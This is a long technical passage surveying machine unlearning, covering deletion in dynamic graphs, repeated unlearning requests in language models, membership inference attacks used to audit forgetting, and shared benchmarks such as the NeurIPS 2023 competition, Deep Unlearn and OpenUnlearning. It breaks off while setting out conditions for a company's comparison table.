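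With sharding, the company has to choose where to put each new record. If it always adds new customers to the smallest shard, it may end up with a split that a new random draw would rarely produce. In Gupta and colleagues' version, each record enters each shard independently with a fixed probability, so adding or removing one customer never affects where the others go. With 20 shards and a probability of one in 20, a new customer's record would enter one shard on average, and each shard that receives it has to be retrained. In 2024, Xu and colleagues described a steady mixture of insertions and removals as an open problem for exact methods. Gupta and colleagues' scheme solves the statistical part of this problem, at least for requests fixed in advance, but retraining after every new customer is impractical for a large model.

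A simple test is to add a group of records, delete that group later and continue with other updates. The resulting model should match one trained on the final dataset, which doesn't contain the group. A method that handles only deletions from the original training set will fail this test or won't support the steps it requires.

### Records whose order matters

Zhang and colleagues define a dynamic graph as a starting graph followed by an ordered list of dated events, such as "Ana connects to Ben on 24 December". A deletion request is an unordered set of events from that list, because it only identifies what to forget. The remaining events keep their order and dates. A request to forget a whole person includes every event that involves them.

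If Ana and Ben disconnect in March, that is a new event for the model to learn from, whereas a deletion request requires the model to behave as if the December event had never been in its training data. The definition also lets the company delete one of ten messages between the same two people, which can't be represented in a static graph that records only whether they are connected.

Deleting the December event also affects later predictions, because it changes Ana's history as of January. The model should still correctly predict the remaining January connections, but lose whatever it learned about the deleted event. Nothing before 24 December has changed. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is hard even to work out which of the remaining events a deletion affects.

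Their framework allows for several kinds of event, but the datasets they used contain only new connections, so their results cover only deleting that kind of event. A good test would delete one of several interactions between the same two people and retrain a reference network on the remaining events in order. It would also check later predictions about those two people separately, since an average over the whole graph could hide an error there.

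### Later requests without further training

Zhang and colleagues found that Gradient Transformation's auxiliary network, after learning from one request, could handle another without more training. On the Wikipedia dataset, this took 16 seconds for DyGFormer, 20 for GraphMixer and 49 for CAWN, which was 25 to 33 times faster than retraining (506, 501 and 1,594 seconds). The AUC stayed within 0.002 of the retrained model's on all three networks, and accuracy on the deleted events differed by at most about two percentage points.

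These speed-ups exclude the first request, when the auxiliary network is trained. For CAWN on the same dataset, the first request took 263 seconds and retraining took 1,903 seconds, a speed-up of about seven times.

The later requests were also closely related to the first. Zhang and colleagues sampled a set of events, used the earlier events linked to them as the first forget set, and then used the sampled events as the later requests. The method might do worse on later requests from an unrelated part of the graph. They warn that the benefit could be limited, because the relationship between deleted and retained data is complex and the auxiliary network never sees a correct weight change in training. In that case, they suggest retraining it for the new request. The experiment covers one dataset and doesn't show what would happen over ten or twenty rounds.

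### Why GUIDE is both static and evolving

Zhang and colleagues mark GUIDE as a method for static graphs, while Xu and colleagues list "Enables unlearning on evolving graphs" among GUIDE's strengths in their survey. Both descriptions are defensible because they refer to different things.

Wang and colleagues designed GUIDE for what they call the inductive setting, where the nodes to be classified later are absent during training and the training graph may grow. This setting fits a fraud detector, which has to classify new transactions every day. GraphEraser assumes that those nodes are already in the graph during training, although without labels.

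One of the datasets used to test GUIDE contains more than 200,000 Bitcoin transactions in 49 snapshots, about two weeks apart. GUIDE divides each snapshot separately into 20 parts. The faster of its two division methods took 26 seconds for the whole dataset, compared with 303 and 1,090 seconds for GraphEraser's two methods. This difference matters if a new snapshot arrives every two weeks. The network was trained on the first 30 snapshots and made predictions for the last 15. This tests how well it performs on later data, but not what happens when new snapshots and deletions alternate.

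GUIDE treats each snapshot as an ordinary static graph. A request can cover a node, a connection or a node's features, but not a single dated event from a continuous history. Zhang and colleagues count a series of snapshots as one type of dynamic graph, but their own work concerns the continuous type. A company that adds a snapshot every two weeks and needs to remove whole accounts could use GUIDE, but one that trains DyGFormer on a log of individual interactions could not. A "graph type" column would be clearer if it distinguished between a single fixed graph, a series of snapshots and a list of dated events.

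GUIDE also keeps the same partition after a deletion, although the deleted nodes' connections and labels helped determine it. Wang and colleagues therefore call the method approximate, even though it retrains every affected shard.

### Repeated unlearning in language models

Repeated unlearning requests are especially difficult to handle in language models, because retraining from scratch is usually too expensive. The MUSE benchmark (Shi et al., 2025) tests sustainability with four consecutive requests to forget news articles. Each round starts with the model from the previous round.

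*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses this test to compare versions of SimNPO, a fine-tuning method meant to be more stable than gradient ascent. The new versions add a contrastive term, which separates the model's internal representations of the forget set from those of other text. The table gives a score for the model's remaining knowledge of the retained articles.

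| Method | After request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 | After request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| SimNPO with a full contrastive term | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| SimNPO with a weaker contrastive term | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 |

A developer who tested only one request would probably choose plain SimNPO or the weaker term. That test could not show that, after four requests, the full term is well ahead and the weaker one has nearly destroyed the model's knowledge of the retained articles.

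However, with the full term, the forgetting score fell from 0.839 to 0.604 over the four requests, while plain SimNPO's rose from 0.556 to 1.000. The full term preserved more knowledge partly by forgetting less each time, and the two methods ended with similar overall scores.

A 2025 survey, *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, calculates that if each request reduced a model's usefulness by 3 per cent, 20 requests would reduce it by about 45 per cent. Real losses may be much less regular. Plain SimNPO lost about 15 per cent of its score on the second request, gained 2 per cent on the third and lost 28 per cent on the fourth, so a company couldn't safely predict the effect of the twentieth request from the first few.

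Part of the loss comes from forgetting more data, which would reduce a model's knowledge even if all the requests came at once. To separate this from the effect of repetition, *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearning batches in sequence with unlearning each one independently, at about the same level of forgetting. Unlearning in sequence did more damage per batch, and the damage grew as the sequence went on, which the paper calls cascading degradation.

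*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) tries to keep requests from interfering with one another by restricting each update to directions that, to a first approximation, don't disturb what earlier requests achieved. Giving each request its own parameters isn't enough to prevent interference, because the parameters still act together when the model produces an answer. The paper reports that the restriction preserved more of the model's usefulness on two benchmarks without weakening forgetting. The approximation is most accurate for small updates, so a long series of large ones would be a harder test.

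Other results over short sequences of deletions are encouraging. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) removed 400 question-and-answer examples about fictitious authors in five rounds of 80. After each round, the model's answers about the deleted examples overlapped with the original text about as much as a retrained model's did. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) tested series of three deletions, including a series that removed sentences about different Harry Potter characters, and found that earlier material stayed forgotten.

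*ICCU* (2026) requires that the model's final behaviour not depend on the order of the requests, a condition many tests omit. Retraining meets this condition because the retained set is the same whichever request came first. For other methods, a tester can run the same requests in at least two orders and compare the final models. *ICCU* also requires that new requests neither bring back material removed earlier nor reduce the model's general ability.

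The *SoK* survey suggests that a company could avoid repeated updates by returning to the original model each time and unlearning everything requested so far. But the company would have to keep a model trained on all the deleted data, and for many methods it would also have to keep the data itself. That may be acceptable for copyrighted books, but it is awkward when a customer has asked for personal records to be erased.

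### Training that continues after unlearning

Most companies keep changing a model after unlearning. They may train it on a new task or adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. The *SoK* survey asks whether such training could undo unlearning but doesn't answer this. *FIT to Forget* adds that compressing a model by storing its weights with fewer digits might also restore some of what unlearning removed.

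The guarantees of exact and certified methods are immune to post-processing in the differential-privacy sense, so later training can't weaken them, provided it doesn't use the deleted data or anything saved from before the deletion. An uncertified method may only have hidden what the model learned from the deleted data, so its developer has to test whether later training brings it back.

The best test is to give the unlearned model and one retrained without the forget set the same ordinary training on new data, then compare them on the forget set. The retrained model is essential because the new data can teach facts similar to the forgotten ones. If both models improve equally, the new data explains the improvement. If the unlearned model improves much more, it probably still contained some of the forgotten material.

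Wu and Lim (2026), in *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, make a similar comparison, but they train on some of the forgotten examples. This measures how easily a model relearns the material, not whether the material returns by accident. The models sort messages to a bank by topic, and the forget set contains every training message for four topics. On unseen messages about those topics, the unlearned version of Apertus-8B initially gave the right answer an average probability of 0.33, against 0.43 for the retrained version. During the new training, its average gain was about 0.16 larger than the retrained version's. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, the difference was only about 0.04, and a control experiment did not link it to the forgotten topics. Each result comes from one trained model, so they don't support a general rule about size, but they do show that low accuracy straight after unlearning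 is poor evidence that a model will be slow to relearn.

### When the possible answers change

*DecisionUnlearn-Bench* refers to "changing schemas" in its subtitle, where a schema is the list of possible answers and their labels. Wu and Lim change that list, but no new records arrive and no customers leave one after another, so the benchmark should not be counted as covering dynamic data.

One experiment replaced meaningful topic names with arbitrary codes. A model retrained without any examples of certain topics still classified 21 to 32 per cent of the deleted messages correctly with the original names, because it could use their meaning, but classified none correctly with the codes. The correct result of a deletion request can therefore depend on how the company labels its topics.

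Shortening the list of topics also raised the target, which is the retrained model's score on the deleted messages. That model got 27 per cent of them right when it chose among all 77 topics. With only 12 options, it got 46 per cent right when the other options were similar topics and 80 per cent when they were random ones. Wu and Lim found that SimNPO closed 59 per cent of the gap between the original and retrained models with the full list, 66 per cent with similar topics and 32 per cent with random ones. When the labels were codes, it closed 61 per cent of the gap with the full list and none of it with similar topics, even though the model's weights were the same.

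This matters to a company that adds, renames or withdraws products and uses the same model to sort messages about them. The company should test the unlearned and retrained models with each list of answers it expects to use, because a good result with the current list doesn't guarantee a good result with a later one, even if nobody else asks for deletion.

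## Running the methods side by side on a shared benchmark

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own method against a few rivals, on data and settings they chose. In a shared benchmark, one team runs every method on the same trained models, with the same forget set and the same test of forgetting. Scores from one benchmark are comparable with each other, but often not with scores from another. In a 2023 competition, plain fine-tuning on the retained set had the worst forgetting score of all the methods analysed. A year later, in a study of 18 methods, fine-tuning tied for first place on accuracy and came third on privacy. Both results can be right, because the two benchmarks tested forgetting in very different ways.

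### A separate attack for each record

A simple membership inference attack applies one rule to every record. For example, an attacker might guess that the company trained on any customer whose outcome the classifier predicts with over 90 per cent confidence. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, call this a population attack. Its weakness is that some records are much easier to predict than others. The rule could wrongly flag a typical customer whom the model was not trained on but predicts with 95 per cent confidence, and miss an unusual customer whom it was trained on but predicts with only 60 per cent confidence.

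Hayes and colleagues build a separate attacker for each record. Their attack, U-LiRA (unlearning likelihood ratio attack), needs many "shadow models", which the tester trains in the same way as the model under attack. Some shadow models train on the record and then unlearn it, and others never see it. The tester notes the probability p that each model gives to the record's correct label, rescales it to log(p/(1 − p)), and fits one bell curve to each group. The tester then checks under which curve the output of the model under attack is more likely.

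Suppose that shadow models that never saw the unusual customer give the right answer a probability of about 0.30, and those that unlearned the customer give it about 0.60. Suppose also that both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the rescaled axis. If the company's classifier gives 0.55, that value is about eight times as likely under the second curve as under the first. An attacker who started at even odds can now be 89 per cent sure that the company once trained on this customer, even though 0.55 is far below the population attack's threshold.

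To compare the population attack with U-LiRA, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training images. They made each network unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images, which gave 10,240 unlearned models for each unlearning method. Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78 per cent of the time. Against the two best unlearning methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55 per cent, which looks close to guessing, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population attack's.

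A formula in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) relates these percentages to guarantees. If a method satisfies the certified definition with given ε and δ, an attacker of this kind can be right at most ½e^ε + δ of the time. With a negligible δ, an accuracy of 55 per cent is compatible with an ε of about 0.1, while 65 per cent would rule out any ε below about 0.26. A weak attack therefore makes it look as if a method could have a much stronger guarantee than it does.

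The results were worse for PaLM 2, a Google language model that Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary text plus 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts and 100 false answers. They tried to remove each group by gradient ascent or by fine-tuning on the rest. For the private facts and false answers, the U-LiRA attack's accuracy never fell below 80 per cent. Fine-tuning hid the random strings after two epochs, but by the tenth the model's loss on them was so high that the attack was as accurate as before unlearning.

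Unlearning can also expose people who never asked for deletion. NegGrad+ made the attack more successful on nearly 70 per cent of the retained images that Hayes and colleagues examined, probably because the method fine-tunes on those images again and makes the model memorise them more. A benchmark that attacks only the forget set can't detect this added exposure.

The weak attack ranked the methods similarly to U-LiRA, so it may be good enough for ranking them, but it can't show that the best one protects anybody. U-LiRA also has a weakness, because it assumes that an image's values follow a bell curve. Hayes and colleagues show a case in which an unlearned image's values didn't, which would weaken the attack. U-LiRA tests also vary in strength, since *Attribute-to-Delete* used 50 base models and Hayes and colleagues had used 256.

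### The 2023 competition

The competition in which fine-tuning did so badly took place at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe how it worked. The task was to take a network that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces and make it forget some of those people. There were 1,121 teams. Each method had to finish in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining takes, and its score was

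F × (retained-set accuracy ÷ retrained model's) × (test accuracy ÷ retrained model's).

F measures forgetting. The organisers collected hundreds of unlearned models and hundreds of retrained ones, and recorded how confident each was about a given deleted photograph. They then looked for the threshold that best separated the two groups, and used its error rates to estimate ε for that photograph:

ε = log((1 − δ − false positive rate) ÷ false negative rate),

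or the same expression with the two error rates swapped, if that is larger. When both error rates are 30 per cent and δ is negligible, ε is about 0.85. When both are 10 per cent, it is about 2.2. The points for a photograph halve with each further step of 0.5 in ε, so the second photograph would earn an eighth as many points as the first. F is the average over all the deleted photographs.

This is a per-example test, like U-LiRA, but it doesn't assume that the confidence values follow a bell curve. The organisers also tried pairs of thresholds, because some methods produced a narrow peak of confidence values that a single threshold couldn't separate from the wider spread of the retrained models.

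Several of the leading entries beat the published methods that the organisers ran for comparison. Most first damaged the network, for instance by resetting some layers or adding noise to them, and then repaired it by fine-tuning on the retained set. The entry with the best F removed 99 per cent of the weights and also lost the most points for accuracy.

Fine-tuning had the lowest F. The fine-tuned model classified 93.6 per cent of the deleted photographs correctly, against 85.6 per cent for the retrained model. Papers often report only this gap in accuracy. It revealed a problem here, but Triantafillou and colleagues also found methods with similar gaps and very different values of F. A model can match the retrained model's accuracy on the deleted photographs while its confidence in individual ones still shows that it trained on them.

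The organisers then tried the methods on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters that they had adjusted to be similar in size to the face data. They ran each method with its old settings, and again after light tuning that tried three values for each of three settings. Only some of the top entries still beat the older methods. The entry that removes 99 per cent of the weights was by far the best with its old settings. Among the older methods, random relabelling did notably well, beating some of the top entries.

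Triantafillou and colleagues are cautious about how much progress this shows, because the entrants had eleven weeks to improve their results on this particular score, whereas the designers of older methods may have had other goals. The FEMNIST results suggest that some of the entrants' lead came from fitting their methods to the competition.

### Eighteen methods on nine combinations

In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet and colleagues tested seven of the top competition entries, eight published methods and three standard baselines: fine-tuning, gradient ascent and random relabelling. They found that researchers compare most new methods only with these three baselines, which makes it easy for a new method to look good. Gradient ascent, for example, came eleventh out of twelve places for accuracy, so beating it shows very little. They recommend NegGrad+ as a replacement.

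The benchmark used five image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, faces, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It tested ResNet-18 on all five and TinyViT, a small vision transformer, on all but the faces, which makes nine combinations. Each combination had ten original models, trained from different random starting points, and the same random 10 per cent of the training images was deleted for all ten. Every method had 300 tuning trials.

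Both winners were competition entries. Masked Small Gradients (MSG) computes gradients that combine descent on the retained set with ascent on the forget set, and resets the weights whose gradients are smallest. It then fine-tunes on the retained set, making smaller updates to the weights it did not reset. Convolution Transpose (CT) swaps the rows and columns of the filters in the network's convolutional layers, then fine-tunes on the retained set. On ResNet-18, CT was on average 10.6 times faster than retraining, and MSG was 5.3 times faster.

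Both methods also resisted U-LiRA. Cadet and colleagues ran this attack only on the best performers, and only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They generated 640 models, far fewer than Hayes and colleagues did. The result is encouraging, but worth repeating with more models and with a test that doesn't assume normal distributions.

CT had come fifth in the competition, but the organisers left it out of their analysis because they couldn't reproduce it. Cadet and colleagues ranked the competition's winner only fourth for accuracy and fifth for privacy, and concluded that it was less reliable on other datasets and architectures.

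MSG ranked first, but on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 it left the network with a test accuracy of 38 per cent, against 55 for retraining and 54 for plain fine-tuning. Cadet and colleagues score accuracy by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy by the retrained model's on each of the retained, forget and test sets, then adding up how far the three ratios are from 1. MSG's ratios were 0.91, 0.69 and 0.69, for a total of 0.09 + 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.71. This placed it fourteenth of the fifteen methods that produced usable models.

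MSG still finished first because of how the ranking works. For each combination, Cadet and colleagues sort the methods into best, average and worst groups, then rank them by how often they land in the best group. A place in that group counts the same on every dataset. With ResNet-18 on handwritten digits, almost every method came within 0.01 of retraining, so the groups there mean very little. On CIFAR-100, MSG's 0.71 still fell in the average group because gradient ascent was so much worse.

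They also counted how often each method was on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method beat it on both accuracy and privacy. MSG was never on it, while CT and fine-tuning were each on it three times out of nine. MSG therefore ranks either first or joint last in the same experiments, depending on the measure, while the evidence for CT is more consistent.

The high privacy ranking for fine-tuning is based on a population attack. Cadet and colleagues themselves suspected that fine-tuning might remain vulnerable, because it does nothing specific to remove the forget set. Plain fine-tuning also did badly in the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, which supports the competition's result. It is a poor choice for anyone who needs privacy, though it is a good baseline for accuracy.

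### What else has to stay the same

A method's rank can change greatly with the architecture. Confuse-Finetune-Weaken, the third-placed competition entry, adds noise to a network's convolutional layers and then fine-tunes the network. On CIFAR-100, it ranked twelfth out of fifteen with ResNet-18, with an accuracy score of 0.44, but tied for first with TinyViT, with a score of 0.10.

The measured forgetting score also depends on the number of original models. To save computation, the competition started every unlearning run from a single original model. Triantafillou and colleagues later used many original models and found that this shortcut had underestimated the winner's forgetting score. The winning method adds no random noise, so runs that start from one model may cover only a small part of the range that retraining produces.

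The most thorough version of the test trains new models for every repetition. With 1,024 models of each kind and 20 repetitions, it requires 20,480 original models and as many retrained ones. Reusing a large set of original models across repetitions took less computation and gave nearly the same scores and a stable ranking of the methods.

Even the order of the training batches can affect the result. Hayes and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 image and made 100 unlearned models that differed only in batch order. For ten of them, U-LiRA wrongly classified the image as one the network had never trained on, so a researcher who tested only one of those ten would have recorded a success.

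The information available for tuning matters as well as the number of trials. Cadet and colleagues chose settings that brought each method's accuracy close to the retrained model's. This is fair to all the methods, but the company wouldn't have a retrained model to aim for. Their results show how well each method can perform with nearly ideal settings. The FEMNIST test, which used settings carried over from another task, is closer to the company's situation.

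There is less evidence about the choice of forget set. In the PaLM 2 experiment, stopping after two epochs would have suited the random strings but not the private facts, so a method with a fixed stopping point could look good or bad depending on what it had to forget. Hayes and colleagues also note that some methods do much worse on small forget sets. Cadet and colleagues always deleted a random 10 per cent, whereas the company in the running example wants to delete 1 per cent, and the 100 customers involved may be more alike than a random sample.

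Hardware mainly affects the timings. Cadet and colleagues timed every method on the same model of GPU and divided the retraining time by each method's time. These ratios are more useful than times in seconds to someone with a different machine. They can still change if a method needs more memory than the new machine has, so a benchmark should also report peak memory.

### Taking the retrained model out of the score

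*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) brings together nine unlearning methods for language models and three existing benchmarks. TOFU contains questions and answers about fictitious authors. MUSE, the source of the test with four successive requests, uses news articles and books. WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security.

The main comparison covers eight methods. Each starts from a Llama model with a billion weights, fine-tuned on TOFU's author profiles, and the forget set is 10 per cent of the questions and answers. Each score is out of 1. "Forgetting" is higher when the model shows less knowledge of the deleted answers, and "utility" is higher when it keeps more of its other abilities. "Privacy" is higher when membership inference attacks give more similar results on the unlearned and retrained models. The overall score is the harmonic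 mean of these three, an average that a single low value pulls down sharply.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
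| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

GradDiff, which works like NegGrad+, ranks last overall but first when the privacy score is left out, while SimNPO falls from first to sixth. The privacy score is the only part of the total that compares a method with the retrained model, which never saw the data to be forgotten. Without it, the goal changes from matching that model to forgetting as much as possible.

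Without the privacy score, the retrained model's harmonic mean is 0.47, lower than that of six of the eight methods. (The paper's table repeats 0.58 here, which is the figure with privacy included.) The retrained model is the ideal result under the formal definition of unlearning, so a ranking that places six methods above it doesn't measure unlearning in that sense. The ranking may still be useful to a developer who only wants the model to stop talking about something.

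The full ranking also has problems. Dorna and colleagues tuned every method for forgetting and utility only, because a developer wouldn't normally have a retrained model to tune against, but they ranked the methods on a total that includes privacy. This is bound to hurt a method like GradDiff, which can forget almost without limit, because the tuning favors settings that forget too much, and those settings lower its privacy score. GradDiff might have ranked much higher if it had been stopped earlier. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of settings can change the order significantly.

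Dorna and Mekala don't seem to have chosen the ranking to favor AltPO, which they also helped design. AltPO ties for fourth in the main ranking and would have come second without the privacy score.

### Testing the tests

Dorna and colleagues also tested the metrics. They trained 30 models on the information about the forget-set authors and 30 without it, varying the wording, the learning rate and the length of training. A good metric should give higher scores to the models that learned the information. They then took about 400 unlearned models, picked out those that were still useful and seemed to have forgotten, and tried to bring the information back by storing the weights with only four bits each and, separately, by briefly training the model on the forget set again.

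For relearning, they divided the retrained model's gain by the unlearned model's gain. If the retrained model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.4, the metric scores 0.5. The faster recovery suggests that the metric had missed some remaining information. Four of the twelve metrics did as follows, with 1 the best possible score:

| Metric | Telling the two groups apart | Four-bit storage | Relearning |
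|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength performed best overall. It measures how much of an answer the model can complete correctly after seeing the beginning. If a model needs the first 5 words of a 20-word answer to produce the other 15, it scores 0.75. The truth ratio compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a similar wrong one. ROUGE counts the words that the model's answer shares with the correct one, so a model can score well by copying the usual phrasing of an answer while getting the fact wrong. ROUGE's 0.79 means that, in about one pair of models out of five, it gives the model that never learned the information a higher score than the one that did.

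Membership inference separated the two groups well but performed poorly once the models were stored in four-bit precision. This weakens the main ranking, because its privacy score combines four membership inference attacks, three of which ranked lowest in the overall assessment of the metrics. The privacy score is essential for keeping the retrained model as the reference, but it is the least robust part of the total. The difference between 0.06 and 0.63 is probably meaningful, but I would put much less weight on the gap between SimNPO's 0.53 and RMU's 0.52.

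The choice of test also matters outside research. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn that a company could publish only the results that make it look compliant. They cite work by Jeon and colleagues in which a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another. A shared benchmark helps prevent selective reporting only if its organisers fix the tests in advance and publish all the results.

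### Are the language-model benchmarks any good?

The sharpest criticism comes from Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. They looked at 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82 per cent tested unlearning with one set of questions about the forgotten material and another about everything else. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31 per cent of the papers. When Thaker and colleagues made small changes to the questions in popular benchmarks, some models revealed information they had supposedly forgotten. Others had lost far more of the knowledge they were meant to keep than the original scores suggested.

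Part of the problem is that benchmark questions about forgotten information are usually unrelated to those about retained information. Suppose a model has to forget one author and remember another. A benchmark asks about each separately, but a user might ask about both in one question. The model could then refuse to answer at all, or reveal what it should have forgotten. Thaker and colleagues found that even a loose connection between forgotten and retained information could cause catastrophic failures.

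They also argue that benchmarks encourage developers to work from the test questions. A benchmark for removing a general subject may provide no separate data to forget, so the questions define what should be removed. A developer could then build a filter that recognises those questions but leaves the knowledge in the model. It also isn't always clear what a good score would be. If a "retained" question depends on forgotten information, successful unlearning should make the model worse at answering it, but the benchmark counts that as damage.

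Rewording a question can change a language model's score on any test. Thaker and colleagues argue that this is only a nuisance in ordinary tests, but in a test of unlearning it may mean that someone's private information has leaked. They also say that unlearning can make a model more sensitive to such changes than it was before. They allowed only coherent questions in the original language and on the benchmark's own topic, so the failures are hard to dismiss as the work of a determined attacker.

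The paper that introduced WMDP warns that testing on it alone may give a false sense of safety, and the TOFU paper says that its benchmark doesn't cover every scenario. Thaker and colleagues quote these warnings, but they found several papers that tested unlearning only on WMDP.

*OpenUnlearning* is the most constructive response of those discussed here, and three of its authors also worked on TOFU. Because TOFU reused its training questions in the test, Dorna and colleagues test on paraphrased ones. They also added more metrics and the two ways of trying to recover forgotten information. These changes make it harder for a method to succeed by suppressing one particular wording. But the benchmark still uses separate questions for forgotten and retained material, so that part of the criticism still applies. Dorna and colleagues agree that this arrangement needs more scrutiny.

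Thaker and colleagues would prefer clearer definitions and methods with proofs, but they admit that existing methods with proofs are largely unusable on language models because of the models' size. For now, a developer who unlearns something from a large language model has little besides benchmarks to check the result, and should add questions that mix forgotten and retained material before trusting it.

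### Which of the three criteria the benchmarks test

| Comparison | Models | Stage of use | Changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS competition | One image network, two datasets | Finished models only | One forget set |
| Cadet and colleagues | Two image networks, five datasets | Finished models only | One forget set |
| Dorna and colleagues | One language model, one dataset | Finished models only | One forget set |

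These comparisons include only post-processing methods, because every method starts from a finished model. SISA and EUPG therefore don't appear in any of them. A company deciding whether to prepare for deletions in advance will learn more from the experiment by Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, which compares SISA and EUPG with a post-processing method. Needing less data also doesn't improve a method's score in these benchmarks. Cadet and colleagues let every method use the retained set, the forget set and a separate validation set.

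On generality, Cadet and colleagues provide the best evidence of the three. The failures they report are as informative as their rankings. An influence-function method failed to produce a full set of usable models on six of the nine combinations, and Fisher Forgetting, which adds noise guided by second-derivative information, failed to do so on all nine. But the two architectures are less different than they sound, because TinyViT contains some convolutional layers. That is why CT and MSG, which were designed for such layers, could run on it. In a transformer without them, CT would have nothing to transpose. The software from Dorna and colleagues supports several families of language model, but their ranking comes from one small model.

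MU-Bench (Cheng and Amiri, 2024) is broader. Cadet and colleagues describe it as covering images, text, speech and video with nine datasets, so it is a better place to look for a method that works on many kinds of data. However, it does not use retrained models. This saves a lot of computation but may make it harder to detect when a method forgets too much, as GradDiff's two scores show.

Graph networks have a separate benchmark, OpenGU. The image and language results can't settle the dispute over GraphEraser and GIF, because they cover neither method and deleting an image doesn't remove connections between other images.

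None of the three rankings in the table covers repeated deletion requests. Cadet and colleagues list this as a limitation and point to a benchmark by Grimes and colleagues that unlearns CIFAR-100 images over several rounds and tests the results with a version of U-LiRA. That benchmark doesn't add new records between deletions or let people choose what to delete after seeing the model's answers, so a company whose data changes in those ways would have to run its own tests.

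## Building a comparison table and choosing a method from it

A company needs its own comparison table because a benchmark can't show whether a method will handle the company's deletion requests or still work after its next change of architecture. The company should first describe the system it runs, then turn each criterion into a condition that a method can fail, and record the evidence for every entry. After that, it should compare the remaining methods on speed and accuracy.

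### Why adding up the marks fails

A quicker approach would be to count the circles in a published table. If a full circle in the table by Zhang and colleagues counts as 1, a half circle as ½ and an empty one as 0, three of the methods tie.

| Method | General | Post-processing | Architecture invariant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphEraser | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| CGU | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GNNDelete | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

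Each method lacks a different property. A company that already has a trained model can't use GraphEraser, however well it does in the other columns. Yet in the total, GraphEraser's empty circle for use on trained models counts no more heavily than the layers GNNDelete adds.

Giving the columns different weights doesn't solve this. Here are the totals under three sets of weights, invented for illustration:

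| Weights: general, post-processing, invariant | GraphEraser | CGU | GNNDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | **5** |
| 2, 1, 3 | **5** | 4 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | **5** | 3 |

Each method's score is the sum of all the weights minus the weight of the property it lacks. The method whose missing property has the lowest weight scores highest, so the choice of weights determines which method is chosen.

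Adding a column can have the same effect. With a fourth column headed "needs no data split", GraphEraser would stay at 2 while the other two rose to 3, even though the new column repeats the reason for GraphEraser's empty circle under "post-processing". Half marks are arbitrary too. GIF scores 2½, more than any of the three, but it gets a half circle because the user must know how many layers the network has. The company that built the network would know this, but an outsider might not and so might be unable to use the method.

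### Describing the system

The description should cover the current network and any planned replacement, what the company saved during training, and which data it still holds. It should also include what a typical request covers, how many arrive and how soon the company must act. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) points out that methods suited to batches become more attractive when requests can wait.

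The description should also include copies of the model. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for models that other organisations derive from an original with too little transparency for anyone to trace. If a partner has fine-tuned its own copy of the company's classifier, unlearning data from the original does not change the partner's copy. A model that keeps learning raises a similar problem within one company, because each version inherits what earlier versions learned.

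The company also has to say what the deletion is for. In *Technologist Roundtable*, Gray and Smith (2025) summarise a discussion among academic researchers and regulators hosted by the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum. They give the example of a dataset with two sentences, one saying that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and the other that John's house is in Washington. A model could infer that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, but a search of the data for that fact would find nothing to delete. Someone who wants to keep Lucy's whereabouts private therefore has to test what the model reveals as well as check which records went into it.

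### Turning headings into conditions

"General" isn't a condition that a method can fail until somebody names the models. For a company with a finished classifier, the three headings might become the following, with invented thresholds:

| Heading | Condition |
|---|---|
| General | Accuracy stays within one percentage point of retraining on both the current network and its planned replacement |
| Post-processing | The method starts from the current weights and uses only data the company still holds |
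| Dynamic | After 26 weekly batches, accuracy on the deleted records and on new ones is within one point of a model retrained without any of the batches |

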